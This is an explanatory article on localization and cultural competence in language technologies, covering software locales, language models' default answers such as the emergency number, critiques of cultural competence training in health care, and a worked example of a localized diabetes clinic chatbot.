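# Localization and Cultural Competence as Goals for Language Technologies

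## What localization means, from software to language models

Localization and cultural competence are two goals for language technologies, the software that translates, answers questions and writes in human languages. Both goals address the difficulty that people who share a language may have different laws and customs. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that was asked in Spanish for the national emergency phone number and answered "911". The Spanish was correct, and the number works in Mexico and the United States, but people in Spain dial 112.

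Localization means adapting a particular system to a specified audience and use, including its language, facts, laws and conventions. An insurer that builds a chat assistant for customers in Spain has localized it in at least this respect if the assistant gives 112 as the emergency number. Cultural competence means the general ability to respond appropriately to people of different cultures, including judging when to adapt and when not to. A culturally competent assistant has to handle a request for the emergency number from anyone, perhaps by listing the numbers for several countries or asking where the person is.

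Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that much current research on culture and language systems would do better to aim at localization, which they consider the more tractable goal. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "localization" means, and the word now has several meanings.

### How a language model arrives at "911"

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, set out the steps. The program splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates every list, drawing on the tokens that came before it. From the last token's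 list the program computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and it rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In short, it computes

P(next token | all tokens so far),

picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. A fluent paragraph of Spanish comes out one token at a time.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The company behind an application usually adds a system prompt, which the user does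 not see, for example to tell the model that it serves the customers of a Spanish insurer. The user's question comes after the system prompt. The model processes both as text to continue, and neither has to name a country.

Nothing in the training procedure ties a language to a place. Spanish-language text comes from some twenty countries, and the emergency number is 911 in some of them and 112 in Spain. A model trained on text from all of them may well be able to produce either number. If the question doesn't name a country, the user gets whichever number training made more probable.

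Text in other languages also influences a model's answers. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", which fits American pumpkins. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct there. The model could give the Japanese answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to get it.

Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish fluency, the ability to write coherent text in a language, from the ability to ground that text in the circumstances of the people who speak it. Almost all of the 32 models they tested tended to give American answers. Even a model without this tendency would have to choose which country's answer to give. French, for example, is an official language of 29 countries, and when the tax year ends depends on which one the user has in mind.

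### Locales in software

Software engineers met a narrower form of this problem decades ago and dealt with it by having the program look up the place instead of guessing it. Their vocabulary is still the clearest available. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines the main terms in its draft *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026). A locale is an identifier for a set of international preferences. It usually indicates a language and often a region, so "es-MX" stands for Spanish as used in Mexico and "es-ES" for Spanish as used in Spain. Internationalization is designing a product so that it can serve audiences that differ in culture, region or language. Localization is tailoring a system to the cultural expectations of a specific market or group.

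Internationalization comes first, and W3C's *Localization vs. Internationalization* lists what it involves. Engineers keep the text that users see separate from the program code, so that translators can replace it. They use character encodings that can hold any script, allow for text that runs from right to left, and have the program fetch date and number formats from a library. A program can be internationalized and still exist only in English. Localizers then supply the content for Mexico or Spain. Doing the work in the reverse order is expensive, and W3C compares it to the repairs before the year 2000, when programmers had to undo the two-digit years built into software.

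Suppose an online shop in Madrid opens a branch in Mexico City. The language stays the same, and a fair amount changes anyway.

| | Spanish (Spain) | Spanish (Mexico) |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | euro (EUR) | peso (MXN) |
| Twelve thousand three hundred and forty-five | 12.345 or 12 345 | 12,345 |
| Short date for 20 April 2024 | 20/4/24 | 20/04/24 |
| Informal "you" to several people | vosotros | ustedes |
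| "You will help him" | often "le ayudarás" | "lo ayudarás" |
| Law behind the privacy notice | EU and Spanish data protection law | Mexican federal data protection law |

A mistake in the number row is the most dangerous. The Sociedad Española de Astronomía explains that countries with a decimal comma have tended to group thousands with a point, while countries with a decimal point have tended to group them with a comma. A Spanish customer may therefore read "12.345" as about twelve thousand, where a Mexican customer reads a little over twelve. The date hardly changes between Spain and Mexico, since LocalePlanet's *ICU Locale “Mexican Spanish” (es_MX)* also puts the day first, but it would change for a branch in Texas. The Microsoft style manual on O’Reilly's site gives the example 6/12/2011, which some readers take as June 12 and others as December 6.

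Forms of address take more judgment. Microsoft's *Spanish (Mexico) Localization Style Guide* recommends the informal "tú", so that the stiff "inténtelo de nuevo" (try again) becomes "prueba otra vez". Google's *Operational areas*, which advises firms that want to sell in Mexico, recommends the formal "usted" for financial and legal products. The two recommendations are compatible, but because both are for Mexico, choosing between "tú" and "usted" requires knowing what the application is for as well as the locale.

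Localizers must also decide how finely to divide a language into varieties. Microsoft keeps separate Spanish style guides for Mexico, Spain, the United States and a "neutral" variety. Most websites offer only "Spanish", which Zhou and colleagues describe as both a practical choice and an ideological one about which varieties deserve support. Users notice when the choice is wrong. In a bug report on Launchpad, where developers track faults in the Ubuntu operating system, a user complained that the Mexican locale formatted numbers the way Spaniards do. Software without a language model can thus make a smaller version of the emergency-number error.

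Locale data are modest in scope. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026) is the standard behind the locale data in most web browsers. It describes a locale as an identifier for preferences that large groups of people tend to share. The data cover such things as dates, numbers, currencies, units, sorting order and the names of countries, but not emergency numbers or tenancy law.

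The larger difference between ordinary software and a language model is how the locale is specified. In ordinary software, it is a setting that the program reads. If the data for Mexican Spanish are missing, the program uses more general data according to a fixed rule that an engineer can look up. A language model has no such setting unless somebody writes the place into the prompt. Otherwise, the place its answer fits depends only on the model's probabilities. In engineers' terms, a model that gives the emergency number 112 once the prompt mentions Spain is internationalized but not yet localized. The analogy is loose because a model, unlike a table lookup, may return different answers to the same input.

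### Applications, answers and national assistants

Once language models enter the picture, people use "localization" for three different things.

In one sense, carried over from software engineering and used by Zhou and colleagues, localization means fitting one application to a named audience. The developer states what the application does and for whom, then adapts it to those people. The application may well contain a general language model, whose weights may stay unchanged. The developer can work on the system prompt, the local documents that the model draws on and the interface, and can check the application with people from the audience. The audience doesn't have to be a country. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a health chatbot, how well patients understand medical language may be a more useful dividing line than nationality.

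Veselovsky and colleagues use the word for a property of the model's answers. They define cultural localization as tailoring a response to the norms, values and context that the language of the question implies. Localization is implicit when the language is the only hint, and explicit when the question also names the place, which they arrange by putting a line such as "I live in Turkey" in front of it. The question's language takes the place of an audience chosen by a developer, and they concede that it is a noisy proxy. For example, they write that when asked in Bengali for a likely local name, the model should prefer "Mohammed" to "George". That seems right, but Bengali is a main language of both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal, where the common names differ, and nothing in the question indicates which of the two the user lives in.

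Companies also use "localization" to mean making a national version of a general assistant. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, and eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports plans for a version for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI also has a localization team that, according to Slator, works on material such as app store content, which is closer to the older trade sense of the term.

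Zhou and colleagues' argument concerns applications with a named audience. Findings about what models do unprompted are still relevant, because developers build on those models and inherit their behavior. But a good score for implicit localization would not be enough, since a model that answered every Spanish question correctly for Mexico would serve an insurer in Madrid poorly. A national assistant meets only half of the condition, because it has an audience (the country's population) but no particular use. The Estonian pilot meets both halves, since it is designed for students to use for schoolwork, and it draws on the local curriculum. A project can therefore fall under two of the three senses at once.

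### Neighboring terms and hard cases

Translation expresses a text's meaning in another language. It is usually part of localization, but either can happen without the other. An American recipe adapted for British readers needs no translation, but its pints have to be converted, because the Unicode Consortium lists the pint at 16 fluid ounces in the American system and 20 in the British. Mor-Lan and colleagues, by contrast, wanted translation without localization. Their test questions had to leave the country unspecified, so they told the translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" and avoid "Knesset", which would have identified the country as Israel.

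Suppose a translator puts an American exam question into Mexican Spanish but leaves the speeds in miles per hour and the weights in pounds. The translation is complete, but the question hasn't been fully localized. Whether this is a fault depends on who will take the exam and why, which the translator can't tell from the text alone. If the question tests division, the units make little difference. If it asks for a sensible estimate of a person's weight, the pupil has to convert pounds before starting on the real task. Changing the units in the question can also cause problems, because 60 miles per hour becomes 96.6 kilometers per hour, and rounding to 100 changes the answer key. For a Mexican nurse preparing to work in Texas, the pounds may be part of what the exam is meant to test.

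Tests for language models have the same problem. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, adapted an English instruction-following test to 30 languages. Chinese has no capital letters, so they changed the instruction to write in them. For India, their example changes a story about a child's Thanksgiving to one about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. They report that machine-translated questions understated the models' accuracy by 7 to 22% compared with localized ones. It is hard to say how much of that gap is cultural, because human reviewers also corrected the translations when producing the localized version, and mistranslated instructions are difficult to follow. The Diwali prompt also asks for the lighting of lamps and the sharing of sweets, which have no counterpart in the Thanksgiving prompt, so the two tasks are not quite the same.

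Personalization adapts a system to one person, using what the system has stored about them or what they have set themselves, while localization adapts it to a group, generally before any member of the group has used it. The two overlap. W3C's definition of localization extends to a "group of individuals", and W3C notes that some cultural preferences are individual. For example, a German speaker may want a list in dictionary order or in phone-book order, and the language tag alone does not specify which. The Unicode Consortium treats the locale as one of many sets of preferences that a website might remember about a user, along with the time zone and a preference for vegetarian meals. A workable test is whether the same change would suit the next member of the audience. Prices in pesos would suit nearly every customer of the Mexico City shop, while a vegetarian menu would suit only some of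 them.

The hardest case for these terms so far is a Turkish speaker who rents a flat in Berlin. She asks an assistant, in Turkish, how much notice a tenant has to give. If the assistant infers her country from the language of her question, it answers from Turkish law. That answer is localized by Veselovsky and colleagues' definition, but it gives her the wrong deadline. Their experiments would not reveal this problem, because the country they name in "I live in ..." is always one where people speak the test language, so they pair Turkish with Turkey.

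The older software standard fits her situation a little better, since it lets an identifier take its language from one region and its defaults from another. The Consortium's example is "en-GB-u-rg-uszzzz", which means British English with American currency, calendar and units. Similarly, "tr-TR-u-rg-dezzzz" would give her Turkish with German defaults. Her prices would then appear in euros, but the identifier contains no information about tenancy law.

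A Berlin tenants' association that builds an assistant for its Turkish-speaking members knows who its users are, so it can decide in advance that the assistant will use Turkish and apply German law. Some words, such as *Kaution* (the deposit), will probably stay in German, since members will see them in their leases. If a member asks about a flat she has inherited in Izmir, the association can treat the question as out of scope and send her elsewhere. A general assistant isn't restricted to one country's law, so cultural competence includes working out which country she means each time, or asking her.

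Localization adapts an existing system, whereas building a separate national or regional model means new training, with a choice of training text and control over the result. OpenAI argues that few countries can develop a leading model themselves and that most will have to adapt one. It has an obvious interest in this view, but training a leading model is certainly expensive. Some countries have built their own models anyway. Chile launched Latam-GPT, an open-source model trained on Latin American material, in February 2026, according to TinyFish's *Latin America's Model* (2026). Such a model may well have better local knowledge, but it still needs localizing for any particular use, because a region can contain many locales. Latam-GPT, like any other model, needs the user's country to answer a Spanish question about the emergency number, because Mexicans dial 911, while Chileans have separate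 numbers for the ambulance, the fire brigade and the police.

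## What cultural competence asks of a language system

Language technology researchers took the term "cultural competence" from health and social care, where practitioners have disagreed for decades about what it means in practice. Researchers in cultural NLP, who try to make language systems work across cultures, have since faced many of the same difficulties.

### A goal for clinics

*Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989) addresses US agencies serving children of color with severe emotional disturbances. It defines cultural competence as a set of "congruent behaviors, attitudes, and policies" that enables an agency or its staff to work effectively across cultures. For example, an agency may sincerely want to involve a child's family in treatment. If it plans only for the parents, but the child's culture counts the extended family too, the plan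 will not work until someone changes it. Knowledge of the client's culture is only one of five required elements. The agency must also value diversity, examine its own culture, watch for misunderstandings that arise when cultures meet, and adapt its services.

They placed agencies on a six-position scale. Cultural destructiveness is at the bottom, and their example is the boarding schools that tried to eradicate Native American culture. Cultural incapacity is next, where an agency doesn't set out to do harm but is too biased to help. Cultural blindness follows, the belief that culture makes no difference and that one approach suits everybody. An agency reaches pre-competence when it recognizes its weaknesses and starts to experiment, though it may hire one minority worker and think that is enough. Competence and proficiency are at the top, and a proficient agency also does research that others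 can use.

Cultural blindness is the position with the clearest counterpart in language systems. Cross and colleagues regard it as well-intended but think it produces services that are nearly useless to all but the most assimilated clients. A model that gives every Spanish speaker 911 as the emergency number also treats everyone alike, and it serves the people whose circumstances match the default. An agency at the competent end of the scale decides what it can and cannot provide, as the Berlin tenants' association did when it referred the question about the flat in Izmir elsewhere.

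Cross and colleagues also saw a danger in their own proposal. Professionals who learn about a culture, they wrote, tend to replace old stereotypes with new ones and assume that every member of a group behaves the same way.

### Lists of traits, and the alternative of asking

Critics came to think that much of the training had gone this way. Jenks (2011) describes how culture can turn into a "list of traits" that health workers have to master for each racial and ethnic group. *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (Tervalon and Murray-García, 1998) describes a nurse who applied one such trait to a patient. A Latina patient lay moaning a few hours after surgery, and a Latino physician remarked to the nurse that the patient seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed this because she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients over-express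 pain.

Tervalon and Murray-García object to treating competence as the mastery of a finite body of facts that a course can teach and an exam can test. They don't object to knowledge itself. A doctor who has never heard of "coining", a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves linear marks on the skin, may mistake a Cambodian child for a victim of abuse. But they point to a study of one emergency department where Latino patients were half as likely as white patients to receive painkillers for the same kind of fracture. A follow-up at the same institution found that physicians rated the two groups' pain similarly. So the doctors apparently hadn't misread the pain, and lessons about how Latinos express it would not have helped. The two studies don't show what caused the difference, or whether a different kind of training would remove it.

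Cultural humility is a proposed alternative to cultural competence. It means treating the other person as the authority on their own culture instead of assuming knowledge of it. It also calls for lifelong self-criticism, correcting the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and partnerships with local communities. One example is a patient who is a Mexican American, a man, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles. Only he can explain how these roles combine and whether any of them affects his illness.

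*Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes a case where the cultural explanation was wrong. A Mexican man in California was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly, and the clinicians attributed this to a radically different understanding of the disease. An anthropologist talked to the father and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and did not have time for the visits.

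Culture did matter in another of their cases. A Chinese graduate student dropped out of treatment because her doctors spoke of "depressive disorder" and "anxiety disorder", terms that carried the stigma of mental illness for her family. The clinicians contacted her again using "neurasthenia", the term she said people used in China. In both cases somebody asked, and Kleinman and Benson recommend asking "What do you call this problem?" rather than "What do Mexicans call this problem?" They also warn that patients can find attention to their culture intrusive.

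Kirmayer (2012), in *Rethinking Cultural Competence*, called for a critical reassessment of cultural competence in psychiatry and discussed alternatives, including cultural safety, which Irihapeti Ramsden and other Māori nurses developed in New Zealand. *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required* (2019) explains that cultural safety focuses on the provider's power rather than on learning ethnic customs, and lets the patient decide whether an encounter was safe. Kirmayer (2013), in *Embracing Uncertainty as a Path to Competence*, praised a clinical seminar for teaching psychiatrists to tolerate not knowing, even though their profession rewards them for always having an answer ready.

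Some of what cultural competence requires of people has no equivalent in software. A language model can't commit to lifelong self-criticism, and it has no upbringing to examine. But a developer can build a system that asks questions instead of making assumptions, accepts correction, and leaves culture out of the answer when the problem has another cause, such as a bus driver's working hours.

### What training did for patients

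There is little evidence that training in cultural competence helps patients. Bhui, Warfa and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural competence in mental health care*, started with 109 potentially relevant papers and found only nine that evaluated the model of training or service they described. All nine came from North America, and only three used quantitative outcomes. In one of the three, staff attitudes and skills changed after the training, but that doesn't show whether patients benefited.

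More studies exist now, and they suggest that training has modest effects that fade. The systematic review *Healthcare Professionals’ Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a study in which dietitians' attitudes improved from 83 to 92% after a course and their competence in consultations from 60 to 80%. Two months later, however, skills and some other measures had declined. In another study, attitudes improved immediately after training and then fell below their starting point.

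The review does report a gain for patients. After pharmacist-led training, the average HbA1c of Asian patients, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 6.9 to 6.7. Among those with poorly controlled diabetes, it fell from 8.0 to 7.65. These changes are small, and the larger one could reflect regression to the mean, since patients selected for high readings tend to have somewhat lower ones next time even without an intervention.

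Other summaries are also inconclusive. *Perceived Discrimination in Health Care Settings and Care Delays* (2025) reports better knowledge and skills among clinicians and some improvement in patient satisfaction, and calls for more rigorous research. *Truth telling and truth witnessing*, on research with Aboriginal Elders in Australia, describes the evidence for meaningful improvement as mixed. The critics' alternatives have not clearly done better. Kirmayer notes that participants rated the seminar on uncertainty highly, but that it is unclear whether most of them changed how they work.

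Culture may still be important in care, and Kleinman and Benson attribute the lack of evidence to researchers rarely measuring outcomes. But staff can learn more about culture without patients benefiting much more. A developer who scores a language model on cultural facts is measuring the equivalent of staff knowledge.

### Four aims and two trade-offs

Zhou and colleagues find general agreement in cultural NLP that systems should be culturally competent, although the field has no agreed definition of culture. They break the goal into four aims. An adaptive system responds differently in different cultural contexts. A discerning one recognizes when adaptation is unwelcome or would rest on a stereotype. An inclusive system works for many cultures, and a nuanced one has detailed knowledge of each. They group the first two aims as competence and the last two as coverage, and consider the groups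 largely independent, so a system might have detailed knowledge of many cultures but fail to recognize when to leave that knowledge out.

The aims within each group conflict. If, of every 100 people who ask about their notice period in Turkish, 80 rent in Turkey and 20, like the woman in Berlin, rent in Germany, an assistant that always adapts to the language will give 80 of them the right deadline and mislead 20. One that never adapts and offers only general advice will mislead nobody, but it will leave 80 people without a specific answer they could have had. The developer can adjust how readily the system adapts, but reducing one kind of error increases the other.

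This holds only while the system knows nothing more about the user. Asking "Which country is the flat in?" removes both errors but adds a turn to the conversation. That is a trivial burden when the user wants to know a tenancy deadline. Asking about religion or ethnicity is a greater burden, since people may not want to explain themselves to get a recipe. Users may also welcome adaptation in only one direction. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of German dialect speakers as evidence that users may want a system to understand their dialect but not to write in it.

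The trade-off between breadth and depth of coverage comes mostly from limited labor. A team that can write and carefully check 3,000 questions could cover 100 countries with 30 questions each or three countries with 1,000 each. Broad projects tend to use nationality and existing international surveys, while deeper ones go to local people, as IndoCulture did for eleven provinces of Indonesia. More money would ease this trade-off, but easing the one between adapting and holding back requires better information about the person asking.

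### What researchers say about their own data

To see how the field handles these aims, Zhou and colleagues read 57 papers on culture from 2022 to 2024 and recorded the limitations stated in them. They also noted which cultural proxies each paper used. A cultural proxy is a measurable stand-in for culture, such as nationality for a cultural group or food for the content of its culture.

| Finding | Share of the 57 papers |
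|---|---|
| Authors say they cover only a small set of cultures | 40% |
| Authors call their own proxy too narrow or too coarse | about 37% |
| Paper uses nationality as a proxy | 36% |
| Authors mention variation within groups that they miss | 28% |
| Authors worry that they collected stereotypes as knowledge | 14% |
| Authors say their data are static while culture changes | 12% |

Except for the figure on the use of nationality, these figures count only papers that acknowledge a limitation, so they are better read as minimums. Only about seven papers in the sample mention static data, yet nearly every benchmark (a fixed set of test questions used to score systems) is static. Zhou and colleagues offer the sample as an illustration, not an exhaustive survey.

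Two other papers reached similar conclusions. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications and found that most current work relies on standard languages or national borders. They give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. A test with one correct answer for "China" would mark answers from a good part of the country wrong. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 hand-picked benchmarks and found that most treat culture either as facts to recall or as attitudes to survey. They compare the factual kind to the "trait list" approaches of early anthropology, a phrase Kleinman and Benson had also used to criticize the training of doctors.

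### Knowing, framing and adjusting

In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) describe what evaluators can look for besides knowledge of facts. They started with three models of human ability from the study of intercultural communication. They dropped the parts about motivation and feeling, which they did not want to attribute to software, and kept the parts that evaluators can observe in a system's text. They arranged these in three levels: awareness, sensitivity and competence.

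Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are from Japan and need help apologizing to an older colleague for a mistake at work. Awareness requires accurate information, such as which Japanese forms of apology suit a senior colleague. Sensitivity concerns how the system frames that information in its first reply. They accept "Japanese workplaces value formality" as accurate, but a system that presents it as a universal rule, without allowing for differences in region, generation or type of organization, risks reinforcing a stereotype.

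Competence, their highest level, appears only over several turns. The user might reply that the firm is a small start-up where everyone is on first-name terms, or that the office is in Toronto and the colleague is Canadian. A competent system revises its draft accordingly and keeps to the revision afterwards. The Toronto reply is possible because the user has said where they come from but not where they work, so a system with excellent knowledge of Japanese etiquette could write an apology that follows it perfectly but doesn't suit the office.

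The example also shows a limit that Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge. The models of human cultural competence they started from came from work with expatriates, students and employees abroad, who meet a culture from outside. A Japanese user in a Japanese firm is an insider and may well know more than the system about the colleague's expectations. Such a user might want help with the wording but not an explanation of Japanese formality.

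In another example from Nejadgholi and colleagues, a user asks a school chatbot why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment, then adds that their own community relies on herbal remedies and rituals and fears that modern medicine dismisses them. The researchers expect the system to adjust its tone to this perspective while remaining accurate. It can do both when the user wants to understand the practice, but if the user asks whether a particular remedy will cure a child's pneumonia, the two demands conflict and accuracy has to come first.

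Their third level is narrower than cultural competence in the general sense, which includes all three levels and the judgment of when not to adapt. The levels cover that judgment less fully. In the case of the bus driver, a conversation about Mexican beliefs could have been respectful, well-informed and responsive and still have been about the wrong thing. The levels also don't require a system to cope with a culture it has no data on, an ability known as meta-cultural competence.

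### Culture as something people do

All these accounts leave open what a system would have to know in order to know a culture. To answer this, Zhou and colleagues draw on sociocultural linguistics, a group of related approaches to how people use language to place themselves and others socially. In 2005, Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall set out five principles for studying identity within this field, and Zhou and colleagues extend them to culture in general.

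Emergence is the principle that identity forms in interaction, rather than existing beforehand and being expressed in speech. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an exchange between two Latina high school students who belonged to rival gangs. Lupe says something in Spanish, and Patricia tells her not to, because her Spanish isn't good enough. The girls disagree about whether Lupe may claim to be Mexican in this way, but both treat Spanish as the sign of being Mexican, and their quarrel strengthens that connection. A database entry such as "Mexicans speak Spanish" would leave out both the disagreement and its effect on the connection.

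Positionality means that identity exists on several levels at once, from nationality down to a role that somebody takes up for a single conversation. The night-school student from East Los Angeles has eight such roles on one short list. Relationality means that identities acquire their meaning from their relations to others, including relations such as genuine and fake, the subject of Patricia's remark. Partialness means that any account of a culture is incomplete, because whoever gives it also speaks from a particular social position. This principle is the least convenient for people who build tests, since it means there is no single correct answer key.

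The remaining principle, indexicality, explains how the connections arise. It is the process by which a word, accent or habit comes to point to a social identity. Zhou and colleagues give the example of fizzy drinks, which many people in the American Midwest call "pop" and many other Americans call "soda". Someone who asks for a pop gives listeners a clue, usually without meaning to, that they come from the Midwest. Linguists call this a first-order index.

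Once people notice that Midwesterners say "pop", the habit becomes something Americans know and joke about. A Bostonian can then say "pop" to imitate a Midwesterner, and a Midwesterner who has moved to Boston can keep the word out of pride or drop it to fit in. The word has acquired a higher-order index, a meaning that depends on people's ideas about who uses it.

Zhou and colleagues write both stages in the form cultural databases use, "In this group, this belief is widely accepted". The two entries look much alike but describe different people. At the first stage, the group is the Midwest, and the belief is that "pop" is the name of the drink. At the later stage, the group is the United States, and the belief is that Midwesterners say "pop".

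A sign's meaning also depends on the occasion. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Asian American high school students who sometimes put on a "foreign" way of speaking. A girl might use it to help her immigrant parents understand her, while two classmates might use it to mock somebody. A system that had learned only one fixed meaning for the style could not tell these uses apart.

A culturally competent system also can't simply copy what a culturally competent person would say, because some signs are unavailable to it however well it understands them. Zhou and colleagues quote a podcast script generated by Google's NotebookLM, in which one host mentions the old Hollywood films "your grandma might watch" and the other agrees that the acting felt more dramatic. Between people, this exchange builds rapport by drawing on shared memories. The program has no such memories, so the remark loses that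 effect once listeners know its origin.

### Do collected facts record only stereotypes?

Several projects in cultural NLP build their databases by collecting statements about cultures from social media and other websites, such as posts about culture shock. Zhou and colleagues use indexicality to argue that this method can only yield stereotypes. A post that reads "Midwesterners say pop" shows what its writer believes about Midwesterners, and the writer may not be from the Midwest. A database of such posts therefore describes the outlook of the people who wrote them, and Midwesterners only incidentally. Zhou and colleagues add that the linguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a linguistic form that people openly discuss, and that everything in the database meets this definition because it was collected from open discussion.

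The argument depends on this technical sense of "stereotype", which does not imply that a statement is false or insulting. "People in Spain dial 112" is true, yet it becomes a stereotype in this sense when a traveler posts it. The argument shows that the database contains testimony, which can be good evidence about its subject if the witness was well placed to know and somebody can check the claim. Zhou and colleagues' milder claim, that such work studies stereotypes primarily and the cultures incidentally, is easier to defend than the claim that it studies only stereotypes.

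They themselves grant that the data have uses. The higher-order meaning of "pop" grew out of how Midwesterners actually talk, so the stereotype is worth checking against recordings of people ordering drinks. Some tasks require the stereotype itself. To explain a joke about Midwesterners, a system needs information about what Americans believe about them, and a developer who wants to keep a system from repeating an insulting belief has to know what the belief is.

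Such data are least reliable where nobody can check them or where conditions have changed. Pittsburgh has a reputation for unpretentious, hospitable, sports-loving people, and Zhou and colleagues trace this style to the immigrant working class of an industrial city. Many residents now work in health care and higher education, but people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in the old way. Data collected from what people say also leave out what they take for granted, since hardly anyone posts about a custom they don't think of as one. The writers are also unrepresentative. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that material from Reddit, X and Wikipedia mostly reflects Western, male, urban and digitally literate users.

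Even a true generalization can do harm when someone applies it to an individual. The nurse's belief about Hispanic patients has the form of a database entry. If it had been accurate on average, it would still have been poor evidence about the woman moaning in front of her. A language system with such an entry needs some way to give it less weight as soon as the user provides more specific information.

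The same reasoning doesn't extend to everything a language model learns. Its training text includes posts about how Midwesterners talk, but also a great deal of writing in which Midwesterners mention pop in passing, which is direct evidence of what they call soft drinks. A model that continues a story set in Ohio may draw on that writing, while one that answers the question "What do Midwesterners call soft drinks?" probably relies more on the commentary. A researcher who builds a database by asking a model for facts about cultures is therefore likely to collect stereotypes.

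It is less clear whether the conclusion covers data from local informants, who Zhou and colleagues say have richer knowledge than large surveys can capture. If a researcher asks a woman from West Sumatra what people there serve at weddings, her answer is also talk about a culture. She may describe the ideal instead of the practice, or the customs of her own class. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize benchmarks that treat one annotator as the representative of a whole culture. The argument therefore applies in part to data from informants too.

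But she has been to the weddings, and the researcher can ask her about things no one would think to post, or ask her neighbors the same question and record where they disagree. The wording also matters. "What did your family serve at the last wedding?" is about something she saw, and the answers of fifty families would show how much the menus vary. Kleinman and Benson similarly prefer to ask patients what they themselves call the problem, rather than asking about their group. Such answers can still be mistaken, because people misremember and are often poor judges of their own speech. But they are reports of what people did, so the stereotype argument has much less force against them than against a collection of posts about culture shock.

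## The argument that localization is the more tractable goal

Zhou and colleagues consider culturally competent systems a distant prospect, because current methods capture little of how people create and dispute culture as they talk. They keep competence as a long-term research aim. For example, they suggest studying comment threads in which people argue about a norm, and recording conversations together with their setting, as one existing dataset does by logging the state of the game the speakers are playing. For applications that developers want to build now, they recommend localization. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

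1. Many of the field's immediate aims do not require general cultural competence.
2. Naming the application limits the knowledge that the system needs.
3. Naming the audience limits how many groups the system has to cover, and brings the choice of whom to serve into the open.
4. Fixing the system's role settles when it should adapt to a user's culture and when it should hold back.

They conclude that localization is the more tractable goal for these immediate aims. A goal is tractable in this sense if a team can state what counts as reaching it and has the people and money to check whether it has been reached. The argument does not show that localized systems are better for their users.

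### A chatbot for one clinic

To compare the two goals, suppose a diabetes clinic in an English city wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions between appointments.

If the clinic aims for cultural competence, it needs an assistant that responds well to anyone who might write to it. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, set out what this involves. Say a patient asks, "What's a good breakfast for me?" The assistant must first detect that the answer depends on culture, unlike the boiling point of water. It must then infer the relevant culture from cues such as the language, the dishes mentioned, earlier messages or the patient's profile, and acknowledge the ambiguity if these cues are insufficient. Finally, it must write an accurate answer that allows for variety within the culture and has a suitable tone.

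If the clinic aims for localization, its staff start by writing down the chatbot's limits. The chatbot will cover meals and prescribed medicines. It will serve patients who can follow a standard English leaflet, those who need plainer English, and those who prefer Bengali. It will draw on the clinic's own diet sheets and never change a dose.

| Decision | Built for cultural competence | Localized for the clinic |
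|---|---|---|
| Questions to handle | Anything a patient might ask | Meals and prescribed medicines |
| People to serve | Anyone, of any background | The clinic's three groups |
| Source of cultural information | The system infers it or asks | Staff supply much of it in advance |
| A patient who may be fasting | The system recognizes fasts in any religion and adapts its advice | The system asks about fasting and refers questions about doses to a nurse |
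| Check before launch | A general test covering many cultures | A test by the clinic's own staff and patients |

The number of test questions gives an idea of the difference in scale. All the figures here are illustrative. A team that tests for general competence might take 200 countries, five groups in each country, 21 topics and 50 questions on each topic for each group:

200 × 5 × 21 × 50 = 1,050,000 questions.

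The clinic has three groups and two topics:

3 × 2 × 50 = 300 questions.

Other reasonable assumptions would leave a similar gap. Dev and colleagues list 13 broad topics of culture, from cuisines to beliefs. With those instead of 21 topics, the general test would still need 650,000 questions. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each answer, the clinic's test takes 25 hours, while the general test with 1,050,000 questions takes 87,500 hours, or nearly 50 years of full-time work for one person.

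The general test is 3,500 times as large as the clinic's. Naming the audience reduces 1,000 groups to three, a factor of about 333, while naming the application accounts for a factor of only 10.5. In this example, the third premise therefore contributes much more to tractability than the second.

Fifty questions are not many when a mistake could put someone in hospital. Even if the chatbot answered all the questions about medicines in Bengali correctly, and they were a random sample of what patients ask, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The clinic could instead write 500 questions for each group and topic, or 3,000 in all, which would take about 250 hours to review. The general team would need 10.5 million questions to be equally thorough.

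### Aims that do not need general competence

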